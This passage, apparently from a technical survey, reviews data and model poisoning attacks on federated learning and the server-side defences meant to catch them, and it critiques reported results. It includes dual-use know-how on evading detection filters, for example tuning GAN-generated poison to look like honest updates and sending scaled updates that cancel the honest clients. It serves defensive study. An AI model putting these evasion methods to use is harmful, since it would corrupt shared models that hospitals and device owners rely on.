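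The larger gain was in avoiding detection. Sun and colleagues tested a filter that reduces each client's parameters to two numbers and flags outliers. With four malicious clients among 20, the filter found an average of 3.5 when they flipped labels but only 0.6 when they used VagueGAN. However, a client that trains on the same generated images in every round sends unusually similar models. A defence that checks for this similarity found an average of 3.9 of the four.

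*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a targeted attack of the same name that uses a conditional GAN, in which both networks also receive a label. The attacker trains the discriminator to accept real images of one class, such as scratched steel, as genuine when they are paired with the label of another class. The generator then learns to produce images of scratched steel when given the other label, so it makes new mislabelled examples automatically. The attacker limits how long the GAN trains so that the resulting model stays similar to honest ones.

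Liu and colleagues tested the attack on pictures of steel defects, power-line faults and surface textures, with eight of 20 clients malicious. They report that its average success rate was 83.97% higher than that of three earlier attacks, including Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping, and that accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. Some test classes were very small. For example, the power-line data had only 20 test images of bird nests, so one image would change that class's success rate by five percentage points.

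A diffusion model may avoid the similarity that makes VagueGAN detectable. It learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps, and different starting noise produces different images. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) uses a diffusion model for an indiscriminate attack. An adjustable poisoning vector controls how harmful the generated data are, and a shortcut through the steps reduces the computation needed to run the method on small devices. The paper compares seven attacks against eleven defences on five data sets and reports that PCDM did more damage than earlier attacks, including label flipping, with fewer statistical anomalies.

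### Federated malware and spam detectors under attack

Federated learning suits malware detection because clients don't have to share their network traffic and app logs, which can reveal a lot about the devices' owners. Rey and colleagues used N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from nine internet-connected devices, including doorbells, security cameras and a baby monitor, recorded before and after infection with malware. Eight clients each held the data from one device, and the researchers used the ninth to test how well the detector worked on new equipment. Without attackers, the federated detector classified 99.4% of the new device's traffic correctly, compared with 98.6% for detectors trained on one device alone.

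The attacks used a version of the data in which 5% of the traffic was malicious. With plain averaging, one dishonest client among the eight ruined the detector through either sign reversal or model cancelling. The detector then flagged either all traffic or none. Replacing the average with the median helped a great deal, but with one client cancelling the model, the F1 score still fell to zero in the worst of 45 runs.

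When three of the eight clients instead flipped all their labels, the median did worse than plain averaging, with an average F1 score of only about 14%. A rule that protects against extreme updates can therefore make the model more vulnerable to clients that train normally on bad data.

Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with more clients. They trained one model to detect spam text messages and another to detect Android malware, each with 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when malicious clients flipped all their labels and the server used plain averaging.

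| Malicious clients | Spam messages | Android malware |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 3.25 |
| 40% | 98.58 | 8.01 |

Bi and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data of at most 5% of clients, and at that rate the loss of accuracy was negligible. They also argue that an attacker who does not fully control a phone can poison only some of its data. For example, a spammer can send messages that the owner mistakes for legitimate ones, but cannot stop other messages from arriving. When 40% of clients had a quarter of their labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.81 points for spam and 1.21 for malware.

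The highest figure for spam is hard to explain. The model was 98.58% accurate without an attack, so a loss of 98.58 points means it misclassified essentially every message, even though 60% of the clients were honest and guessing would have been right about half the time. The malware results may be too favourable, because all the malicious apps dated from 2010–2012 and all the harmless ones from 2015 or later. The detector could partly distinguish them by age, and well-separated classes tend to resist poisoning, at least in the linear models that Suya and colleagues studied.

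For model poisoning, Bi and colleagues consider it realistic for at most 1% of clients to be malicious, or two of their 200. At that level, three published attacks reduced accuracy by at most 1.52 points for spam and 0.14 for malware. One client was enough to ruin the model in the N-BaIoT experiment, but that attack was very different. The attacks Bi and colleagues chose keep malicious updates close to honest ones to avoid detection, which also limits the damage they can do to a plain average.

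If each round uses 20 clients chosen at random from 200, and two of the 200 are malicious, about 19% of rounds include at least one malicious client. In a round with one attacker and equally weighted clients, an attacker that does not care about detection can cancel the other 19 clients' changes by sending their average multiplied by −19. It could also send a larger change, because plain averaging does not limit the size.

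## Screening updates by distance, clustering and history

A server that sees each update separately can defend against dishonest clients by replacing the average with an aggregation rule that limits the influence of outliers, or by excluding clients that look malicious and averaging the updates from the rest. Many defences do both.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates*, describe the three standard rules. "Byzantine" is the usual term for clients that may send anything at all. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the updates in one round. The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter k separately and takes the middle value,

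median(x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ).

The trimmed mean sorts the n values of a parameter, drops the t smallest and the t largest, and averages the rest:

(sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2t).

Krum compares whole updates. The server has to assume a number f of malicious clients. It gives each update the score

score(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates j closest to i,

and adopts the update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

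Suppose seven clients each send a change to two parameters. A, B, C and D are honest and have similar data. E is honest too, but has unusual data. F and G are malicious.

| Client | Update | Krum score (f = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 7 |
| B | (2, 1) | 5 |
| C | (2, 2) | 3 |
| D | (3, 2) | 7 |
| E | (2, 8) | 110 |
| F and G | (−9, 3) each | 223 |

The average of the five honest updates is (2, 3). The rules give these results:

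| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1.14, 3) |
| Median | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean, t = 2 | (1.67, 2.33) |
| Krum | (2, 2), the update from C |

All three rules keep the first parameter moving in the right direction, but they discard most of E's contribution to the second. A less extreme attack can easily mislead Krum. If F and G both sent (1, 1), the distance between them would be zero and their score would be 2, so Krum would adopt their update.

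Each rule depends on an assumption about the attack. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that rules like the median look for abnormal values in individual parameters, while distance-based rules like Krum rely on honest clients forming a cluster.

### Why honest minorities look malicious

Client E might be a phone whose owner writes in a rare language, or a hospital with unusual patients. Its update is far from the others because its data are different. The problem can get worse during training if the server keeps discarding E's updates. The model then fits the majority better and better, so the majority's updates shrink while E's stay large.

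*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an extreme example in which no single client represents the whole group. Among an odd number of clients, about half send +1 and the rest send −1, so the true average is close to 0. The median is either +1 or −1, and Krum also picks one of the two.

They measured the effect on handwritten digits. The first two columns of results come from 20 honest clients and a data set in which some digits are much rarer than others. The last column comes from a separate test with balanced classes and five malicious clients out of 25, so its figures can be compared only with one another.

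| Rule | Even client data, no attack | Uneven client data, no attack | Uneven client data, 20% of clients malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. When client data were uneven, models trained with it or either of the other two robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits, even without an attacker. In the last column, the malicious clients all copied the update of one honest client. A filter cannot distinguish a copy from the original, but the copies give that client's data six times its proper weight. Plain averaging withstood this attack better than the median or Krum.

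Karimireddy and colleagues propose two remedies. Bucketing sorts the updates into random groups of s, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than single updates do. The price is that one malicious client spoils a whole group. With 20 clients, two of them malicious, groups of two can raise the malicious share from 10% to 20%. Centred clipping starts from a guess v at the average and computes

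v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

so an update farther than τ from v counts as if it were only τ away. Every client keeps some influence, which may be why this rule did so well in the table.

### An error that no rule can remove

Better rules can reduce the harm to honest minorities, but there is a limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, consider n clients, f of them malicious, and a server that wants the lowest average loss over the honest ones. They describe the spread of honest data with two numbers. At any model, the honest clients' gradients differ from their average g by a mean squared distance of at most

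G² + B²‖g‖².

At the best model g is zero, so G measures the disagreement that remains there. B measures how fast disagreement grows as the model moves away. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss closer to the minimum than

(1/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²,

where μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), the error has no upper limit. That threshold is half of the clients when B is 0 but only a third when B is 1. Earlier theory assumed that B is 0, which does not hold in general even for fitting a straight line by least squares.

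The proof uses two groups of clients whose updates conflict. Suppose ten clients train a single parameter θ, and each has the loss ½(θ − a)², where a is the value of θ that best fits its data. Eight clients send updates consistent with a = 0, and two send updates consistent with a = 1. The server is given the number of malicious clients, which is two, but not their identities.

- If the two clients that favour 1 are malicious, the best value for the honest clients is 0.
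- If two of the eight are malicious and merely imitate the majority, the honest clients are six that favour 0 and two that favour 1. The best value for them is 0.25.

The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must return the same value in both. That value is at least 0.125 away from the best value in one of them, which gives a loss of at least ½ × 0.125² = 0.0078. The formula gives the same figure, with μ = 1, B = 0 and G² = 0.1875. If the smaller group's best value were 2 instead of 1, G² and the unavoidable loss would both be four times as large. With four malicious clients instead of two and the same G², the unavoidable loss would be six times as large.

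More data per client would not help, because the two groups would still disagree. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument, in which the aggregation rule returns the same result for two problems with different minima. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) shows that the known upper limits on the error, which depend on G, B and the quality of the aggregation rule, cannot be improved in general. The limit disappears if G is zero, which happens when one model fits every honest client's data perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues show that exact learning is possible when clients differ only mildly or the model is large enough.

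### The signals that filters use

Filters are meant to overcome this limit by using information beyond the distances in one round, and the main ones differ in which information they use.

FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, is designed to detect collusion. It is based on the assumption that malicious clients pursue the same goal and therefore send similar updates, while honest clients with different data send more varied ones. The server adds up each client's past updates, measures the cosine similarity between these totals (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite), and lowers the weight of clients whose totals are very similar. The method is suited to defending against an attacker who operates many fake clients. It does not work against a single malicious client, because no other client sends similar malicious updates, and it may penalise honest clients with similar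 data.

FLTrust measures agreement with trusted data. The server keeps a small clean data set and computes its own update g₀ from it in every round. Each client update gᵢ gets the trust score

Tᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of gᵢ and g₀).

The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by the trust scores. If g₀ is (1, 0), a client that sends (3, 4) has a trust score of 0.6 and its rescaled update is (0.6, 0.8). A client that sends (−9, 0) has a score of zero. An attacker therefore gains nothing by scaling up an update or reversing it. An attack that stays close to the honest direction still gets through, and the server may screen out an honest client if its own dataset lacks data like that client's.

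Auror and FLAME rely on clustering. Auror, from 2016, splits the clients' values for each parameter into two clusters. It removes clients that fall into the smaller cluster for too many of the parameters whose clusters are far apart. FLAME compares the directions of whole updates and keeps a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. It then shortens unusually long updates and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that remains. Both filters assume that most clients are honest. A method that always makes two clusters will split the honest clients even when nobody attacks.

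FLDetector checks whether a client is consistent over time. It predicts the next update from the previous one and the change in the global model,

predicted gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t − 1) + H · (w(t) − w(t − 1)),

where H approximates the second derivatives of the loss. Clients whose updates differ from the predictions over several rounds get a high suspicion score. This comparison is between a client and its own past, so unusual data alone should not make a client look malicious. But the server needs to know who sent each update and to hear from the same clients repeatedly, which is unrealistic when it samples a few phones from millions.

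Li and colleagues use history without tracking individual clients. Their server splits the updates into two groups by direction and excludes the smaller group only if the two differ enough. It then takes the median of the remaining updates and compares it with a running average from past rounds. If the two point in opposite directions, the server ignores the whole round. Otherwise, the more they disagree, the smaller the step it takes. This can stop a sudden attack by most of the clients in a round, although a slow, steady one would shift the running average too.

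Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, look at how each client's model behaves. The server feeds 100 random noise inputs into every submitted model and records the activations, which are the outputs of the network's internal units. It trains an autoencoder on the activations of the current global model, uses it to give each client an error score e, and removes every client for which

e > mean + λ × standard deviation,

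with λ = 2. The server needs no trusted data. Hallaji and colleagues tested the filter with 50 clients, up to 20% of them malicious, and report that it did better than the other defences against flipped labels, altered images and backdoors.

FedNIA's threshold limits how many clients it can remove in one round. Hallaji and colleagues justify the threshold's form with Cantelli's inequality, which implies that at most 1/(1 + λ²) of any set of scores can lie λ standard deviations or more above the mean. For λ = 2 this is 20%. Suppose ten of 50 clients are malicious and all score 1, while the honest ones score 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the threshold is exactly 1 and the filter removes nobody. In practice the scores vary and the filter would catch some of the ten, but never all of them in one round. FedNIA's design assumes only that malicious clients are a minority,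 which is too weak an assumption for this threshold.

### GShield: a profile from the first rounds

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, first learn what honest updates look like and then compare later updates with that profile. The first 5, 10 or 15 rounds are "safe rounds", in which the server assumes that there are no attackers. In each of them it:

1. takes the part of each update that belongs to the network's last layer;
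2. computes the cosine similarities between clients and splits the clients into two clusters;
3. keeps the larger, denser cluster and averages only its updates;
4. records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster.

Averaging these records over the safe rounds gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In later rounds, the server accepts a client with similarity score s only if |s − μ|/σ is below a threshold.

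The tests used 50 clients with uneven data, and the malicious ones relabelled one class as another. The table shows recall for the attacked class with five safe rounds and 25% of clients malicious. The first two data sets contain network traffic and the other two contain images.

| Data set | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 76.8% |
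| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 54.0% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.5% | 88.8% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| EMNIST digits | 86.8% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

The abstract gives the improvement as 43% to 65%. These figures match GShield's percentage-point leads over two rivals in one setting, CIC-Darknet2020 with 5% of clients malicious and five safe rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same share of malicious clients and number of safe rounds, GShield led FLAME by 0.4 points. Some of the rivals' results are also erratic. On CIC-Darknet2020, Krum's recall was 36.1% with 5% of clients malicious and 60.2% with 10%, although more attackers should not improve recall.

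GShield needs no clean data set, but its safe rounds serve the same purpose as trusted data. In the tests, malicious clients joined only after these rounds. An attacker present from the start could influence the profile, and the results do not show how much that would matter. The profile is also fixed, although the similarity between honest updates can change during training.

### EnCAgg: a few clients known to be honest

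*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires at least two clients known to be honest, but does not assume that most clients are. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, then runs DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points with enough neighbours within a given radius and leaves isolated points as noise. The radius is set from the distances between the known honest clients' updates.

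The server keeps the cluster that contains the known honest clients, or the nearest cluster if those clients are isolated. It drops members more than three radii from every known honest client, to stop attackers from building a chain of updates that leads away from the honest group. It keeps isolated points for the moment, because they may be honest clients with unusual data. A small generator network then places artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. In a second round of clustering, these points connect the cluster to honest clients just outside it. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the cluster.

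The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The attack, "A Little Is Enough", shifts updates slightly against the honest average. Malicious clients could behave honestly in some rounds, so the percentages are upper limits.

| Defence | No attack | 10% of clients malicious | 60% of clients malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
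| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

With 10% of clients malicious, EnCAgg was barely better than FLGuardian, which clusters updates layer by layer and needs no known honest clients. EnCAgg's main advantage is at 60%, where every defence that relies on an honest majority must fail. But the comparison at 60% omits an obvious baseline, averaging only the updates from known honest clients, which EnCAgg itself does when its clustering fails. It is therefore unclear how much the clustering adds. The generator seems to matter little, since removing it in a test on news recommendation lowered performance by about 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 for removing the projection.

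An attacker can exploit the projection by matching the honest clients in two directions and deviating in all the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the honest updates and the defence. With 60% of clients malicious, accuracy was 94.7% under EnCAgg and at most 76.1% under the other defences.

### STAR-FL: similarity, history and a vote on signs

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) combines three defences against backdoors. The first splits the clients into two clusters by their last-layer updates and flags the cluster whose members are more alike. GShield does roughly the opposite and keeps the denser cluster. Neither choice is right in general. Clients that train on the same trigger may resemble each other more than honest clients with varied data do, but honest clients form the tighter cluster if their data are similar and the attackers are not coordinated.

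The second defence compares each client's update with a running average of that client's past updates and flags the smaller group of inconsistent clients. According to the paper's text, the server excludes clients flagged by both checks, but its algorithm keeps only clients that pass both, so one flag is enough to exclude a client.

The third defence is a vote on every parameter. The server adds up the signs of the remaining updates, +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. If the size of the total exceeds a threshold of 3 or 4, it applies the average change. Otherwise it applies the change in reverse. This rule can reverse a change that most updates support. With ten updates and a threshold of 4, if seven updates increase a parameter and three decrease it, the total is 4, which does not exceed the threshold, so the server reverses the change.

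In the main comparison, 30% of 20 clients were malicious, and client data were even for the two data sets shown.

| Defence | Backdoor success, Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100.0% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.5% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Median | 77.4% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| FoolsGold | 39.5% | 71.3% | 75.0% |
| Sign vote alone | 48.6% | 43.6% | 74.7% |
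| STAR-FL | 3.6% | 4.1% | 72.6% |

The filters contribute at this share of malicious clients, since the backdoor still succeeded almost half the time with the sign vote alone. With 10% of clients malicious, the filters added little. The vote alone limited the backdoor's success rate to 1.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.3% and 3.2% for the full system. STAR-FL also lowers accuracy, by about six points on CIFAR-10 compared with training without an attack.

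Uneven client data weaken the defence considerably. Tabassum and Wu divided the data with a standard method in which a smaller α means a more uneven split. With 30% of clients malicious and α = 0.5, the backdoor worked on 20.1% of Fashion-MNIST images and 13.0% of CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 42.7%. They report no accuracy for the same split without an attack, so it is unclear how much the defence contributes to that low accuracy. Honest clients with different data disagree on more parameters, so the vote would reverse more of them.

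All these tests use high shares of malicious clients. Li and colleagues tested with about 34%, but they say that operators of real systems usually keep faulty and malicious clients below 1%.

### Screening updates that the server cannot see

*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that robust rules typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. Secure aggregation, however, hides individual updates from the server. One compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups and screen the group totals. The server then cannot see any single update, but it has to discard a whole group to remove one malicious client. Other systems screen updates while they are encrypted or divided. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including BREA, which runs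 a version of Multi-Krum on data split among several parties, and ShieldFL, which computes cosine similarities on encrypted updates. This kind of screening requires comparisons, and even sorting a list of hidden values takes a lot of computation because the program cannot skip steps based on what the values are.

Lesaignoux and colleagues address a different problem, a server that cheats. A server that filters clients could exclude a competitor's updates or replace the result, and the clients would not know. Their protocol lets anyone check the filtering:

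1. Each client scales its model parameters to a standard length and publishes a commitment to each value. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. The server, which also receives the values themselves, averages them and computes each client's cosine similarity to the average.
3. It excludes clients below a fixed threshold T and averages the rest.
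4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it did all this correctly. Such a proof convinces a verifier without revealing the updates, which clients the server excluded, or how many.

The choice of filter follows from the cost of proving it. Medians and Krum require sorting or many pairwise distances. A cosine similarity requires a division and a square root, but the server can avoid both by proving an equivalent statement about the average model w̄ and the client's model wᵢ:

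(w̄ · wᵢ)² ≥ T² ‖w̄‖² ‖wᵢ‖² and w̄ · wᵢ ≥ 0.

This simple filter worked about as well as rules that are harder to verify. Across six attacks and three data sets, it lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without an attack. The median lost 2.8 and Krum 4.1, even though Krum was given the true number of malicious clients. FLAegis, a more complex filter on which the protocol builds, lost 1.8. On handwritten characters, the new filter classified every client correctly under five of the attacks. Under the sixth, it classified about 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and about 81% when 40% were.

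At the scale tested, the proofs took minutes to generate and check and filled hundreds of megabytes. Most of this overhead grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters. That may be acceptable for a few hospitals training a model together over months, but much less so for a large model on millions of phones. The protocol also does not resolve the conflict with secure aggregation, because the server still sees every update in full. The protocol hides updates only from other clients and outside auditors.

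## Detecting abnormal updates by reconstruction error

Most of the filters described so far compare the clients in a round with one another. A server can instead learn in advance what normal updates look like and check each client against that. The usual tool is an autoencoder, which FedNIA applies to activations.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input x into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z alone. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the reconstruction error,

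‖x − x̃‖²,

where x̃ is the rebuilt copy. Because z is much shorter than x, the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in its training examples, and it generally does badly on inputs that lack them.

Suppose updates have two parameters, and in normal updates the second is always twice the first. A linear autoencoder can then describe an update by its position along a line. It reconstructs (1, 2) perfectly, but it turns (3, 1) into (1, 2), the nearest point on the line, with a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5. It also perfectly reconstructs (−1, −2), which reverses a normal update, and (100, 200), which is a hundred times too large. Practical detectors use nonlinear networks, which also learn the rough range of normal updates. These networks usually reconstruct such inputs badly, but they are not guaranteed to.

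In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in z, and the decoder works from a random draw from that bell curve. The loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error. For each number in z, the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is 0 when μ is 0 and σ is 1. It rises to 2 if μ increases to 2, and to about 1.8 if σ instead shrinks to 0.1. The penalty therefore grows when the encoder places an update far from the others or describes it very precisely, which discourages the encoder from memorising individual training updates.

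### Li and colleagues' detector

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, trained a plain autoencoder on parameters that the server had collected in earlier rounds. That leaves open how the server knows that those came from honest clients. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, switched to a VAE and had the server produce the normal examples itself:

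1. Before federated learning starts, the server trains a copy of the model on public data and saves its parameters repeatedly along the way.
2. It shortens each saved copy to a vector of randomly sampled parameters and trains the VAE on these vectors.
3. In each round, it shortens every client's update in the same way and computes its reconstruction error.
4. It excludes every client whose error is above the round's average and combines the remaining updates by federated averaging.

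The sampling keeps the detector small. In the 2019 version, the server took 3,000 values from the last convolutional layer, about a third of that layer's weights. An attacker who changed only the other layers would not affect the sample.

The 2019 version also offered a softer rule that keeps all clients but weights each one by

number of examples / (1 + error)².

A client with an error of 6 gets 8% of the weight of a client with an error of 1 if both have the same amount of data.

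The 2019 tests used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,500 people, and treated each person as a client. Twenty clients took part in each round, and 30% of them reversed the sign of their parameters, added noise, or trained to increase the loss. Excluding clients with above-average reconstruction error gave almost the same accuracy as training without attackers. Under sign reversal, accuracy was at least 10% higher than with the geometric median.

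The 2020 tests covered two sets of handwriting images and one of tweets, with 20 to 50 attackers among 100 clients. The attacks included sign reversal, added noise and backdoors. The lowest F1 score for detecting malicious clients was 0.87, for a backdoor on FEMNIST. If the detector excluded as many honest clients as it missed malicious ones, that score means it missed about 13% of the attackers.

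### A threshold that moves with each round

The table applies the average-error rule to four invented rounds with ten clients each.

| Round | Honest errors | Malicious errors | Threshold | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | none | 1.0 | 3 honest |
| One attacker | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 malicious |
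| Four similar attackers | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3.0 | 4 malicious |
| Four unequal attackers | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 20, 2, 2, 2 | 3.2 | 1 malicious |

When all the attackers have similar errors, the average error always falls between theirs and the honest clients', even if most clients are malicious. FedNIA's threshold, by contrast, can fail once 20% of clients are malicious. But the average rule excludes at least one client in every round unless all the errors are equal, so it excludes honest clients even when nobody attacks. In the last round, one crude attacker raises the threshold enough to let three subtler ones through. The 2019 version also allows the median as a threshold. In the same round, the median of 1.15 would exclude all four attackers and one honest client, but a median rule can exclude up to half the clients in any round.

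Gu, He and colleagues (2021), in *FREPD*, added a second check because they considered the average error too crude a cutoff. Their server trains a VAE on updates from the first five rounds, which they assume are honest, and fits a probability distribution to the errors of those updates. In later rounds, it first excludes clients above the average error, then those whose errors are improbable under the fitted distribution. If honest errors had ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, the second check would probably catch the three attackers with errors of 2, but it would not bring back honest clients that the first check had excluded. Some of the test attacks were very easy to spot, such as setting every parameter to 100 or adding noise with a standard deviation of 20.

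### Conditional detectors

The encoder and decoder of a conditional VAE both receive extra information about the input. *Detecting Malicious Model Updates from Federated Learning on Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Gu and Yang, 2021) uses the number of the training round, which could in principle help the detector judge what is normal at that stage. According to *FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024), the server in this method, FedCVAE, subtracts the round's geometric median from each client's sampled vector and feeds the result into a conditional VAE that it has never trained. The reconstruction error is near zero for vectors near zero and increases with the size of the vector.

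FedCVAE therefore needs no public data, but its error mainly measures distance from the geometric median. Its network is untrained, so it has not learned how normal updates change from round to round. The geometric median is also reliable only if most clients are honest.

Like FedNIA, Bellafqira and colleagues' method, FedCAM, examines activations. It takes them from a hidden layer and uses 100 labelled test images as input instead of random noise. A conditional VAE, which also receives the image labels, then reconstructs the activations. The server trains this VAE beforehand on activations from its own model. As in Li and colleagues' method, the threshold is the round's average reconstruction error.

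In the tests, the server picked 50 of 1,000 clients per round, and 10% or 30% of the clients were malicious. The clients held evenly distributed handwritten digits. Both FedCVAE and FedCAM coped with sign reversal and added noise. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients put a white square on images of 8 and relabelled them as 3. FedCVAE let many of these updates through, especially with 30% of clients malicious, while FedCAM blocked the backdoor from the start. The square covered about an eighth of each image, and a smaller trigger might change the activations less.

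*A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2024) also avoids working on raw parameters. It converts each client's model into heat maps, examines them with an autoencoder, and adds a voting step to reduce mistaken exclusions.

### Combining gradients with reconstruction

*Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection via Gradient and Reconstruction Analysis* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) uses an autoencoder to rebuild each client's data rather than its update. A second check flags clients whose gradients are unusually large compared with those of honest clients. Together, the two checks had an AUROC of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.65 for a convolutional autoencoder alone. The evidence is thin, and the paper labels two of its other detection curves "hypothetical".

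The reconstruction check has weaknesses. Label flipping changes neither the images nor their reconstruction error, so only the gradient check can help detect it. In the published algorithm, each client trains the autoencoder on its own data, so the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct poisoned examples well. The autoencoder also runs on the client's device, so a dishonest client could report any value for the error.

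In *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders* (2025), clients also compute the reconstruction error on their own data, which are images of kidney stones. The server weights each client by combining this error with a measure of how far the client's parameters have moved. The server measures this movement itself, so a client cannot simply misreport it.

### SecureFed and subspace monitoring

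Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of updates varies most. The linear autoencoder in the example does the same thing, keeping one direction and discarding the rest. A defence can examine either what PCA keeps or what it discards.

Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *SecureFed*, examine what it keeps. Their server reduces the current updates to five directions, clusters the clients and gives each an anomaly score A. It also tests each client's model on stand-in data, which gives a loss L, and measures the size G of the client's gradient. The trust score is

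α(1 − A/τ) + β(1 − L/L_max) + γ G/G_max,

where τ is a threshold and α, β and γ are weights. The server sorts clients into three zones by trust and gives the higher zones more influence on the average.

The last term rewards large gradients, whereas most defences do the opposite. If one client's gradient is ten times larger than any other client's, that client receives the full γ and every other client receives at most a tenth of it.

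The tests used evenly distributed handwritten digits, 20 clients and only three rounds, and malicious clients flipped the labels of one class. With 48% of clients malicious, SecureFed raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.5%. With 30% malicious, it made little difference (93.1% against 92.7%). Most of the benefit came from testing the models on stand-in data. Removing that data cut the detection rate from 75% to 38%, while removing PCA cut it to 67%.

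In *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023) found that honest updates mostly vary in far fewer directions than there are updates. Their server finds these directions from 50 start-up rounds assumed to be free of attacks. It then measures the length of each later update's residual, the part outside these directions that PCA discards, as the residual filter does for training examples.

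The server ranks the clients by their residuals in each round, converts the ranks into scores and keeps a running total for each client. It subtracts a small allowance from each total every round and never lets a total fall below zero. If all honest clients have similar data, each is equally likely to get any rank, so the server can work out the false alarm rate by simulation before training starts. With five clients, an allowance of 0.25 and an alarm limit of 3.28, a client that always ranks highest gains about 1.15 per round and usually triggers the alarm after three or four rounds.

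The table shows the average number of rounds until an alarm when one of five clients was malicious. The clients held handwritten digits, and the limits allowed one false alarm every 30 rounds on average.

| Attack | Monitoring residuals | Monitoring update size |
|---|---|---|
| One label in 250 flipped | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Noise added to images | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Noise added to parameters | 4.3 | 22.3 |

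Residuals were especially useful against noise in the parameters, which points in all directions and so lies mostly outside the few directions that honest updates use. But reversing an update does not change the length of its residual, so a client that only reverses the sign would go unnoticed. The delay also matters because model replacement can install a backdoor in a single round. Xie and colleagues consider only indiscriminate attacks and acknowledge that the method assumes clients have similar data. An honest client with unusual data might rank highest repeatedly and trigger the alarm.

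### Testing the assumptions

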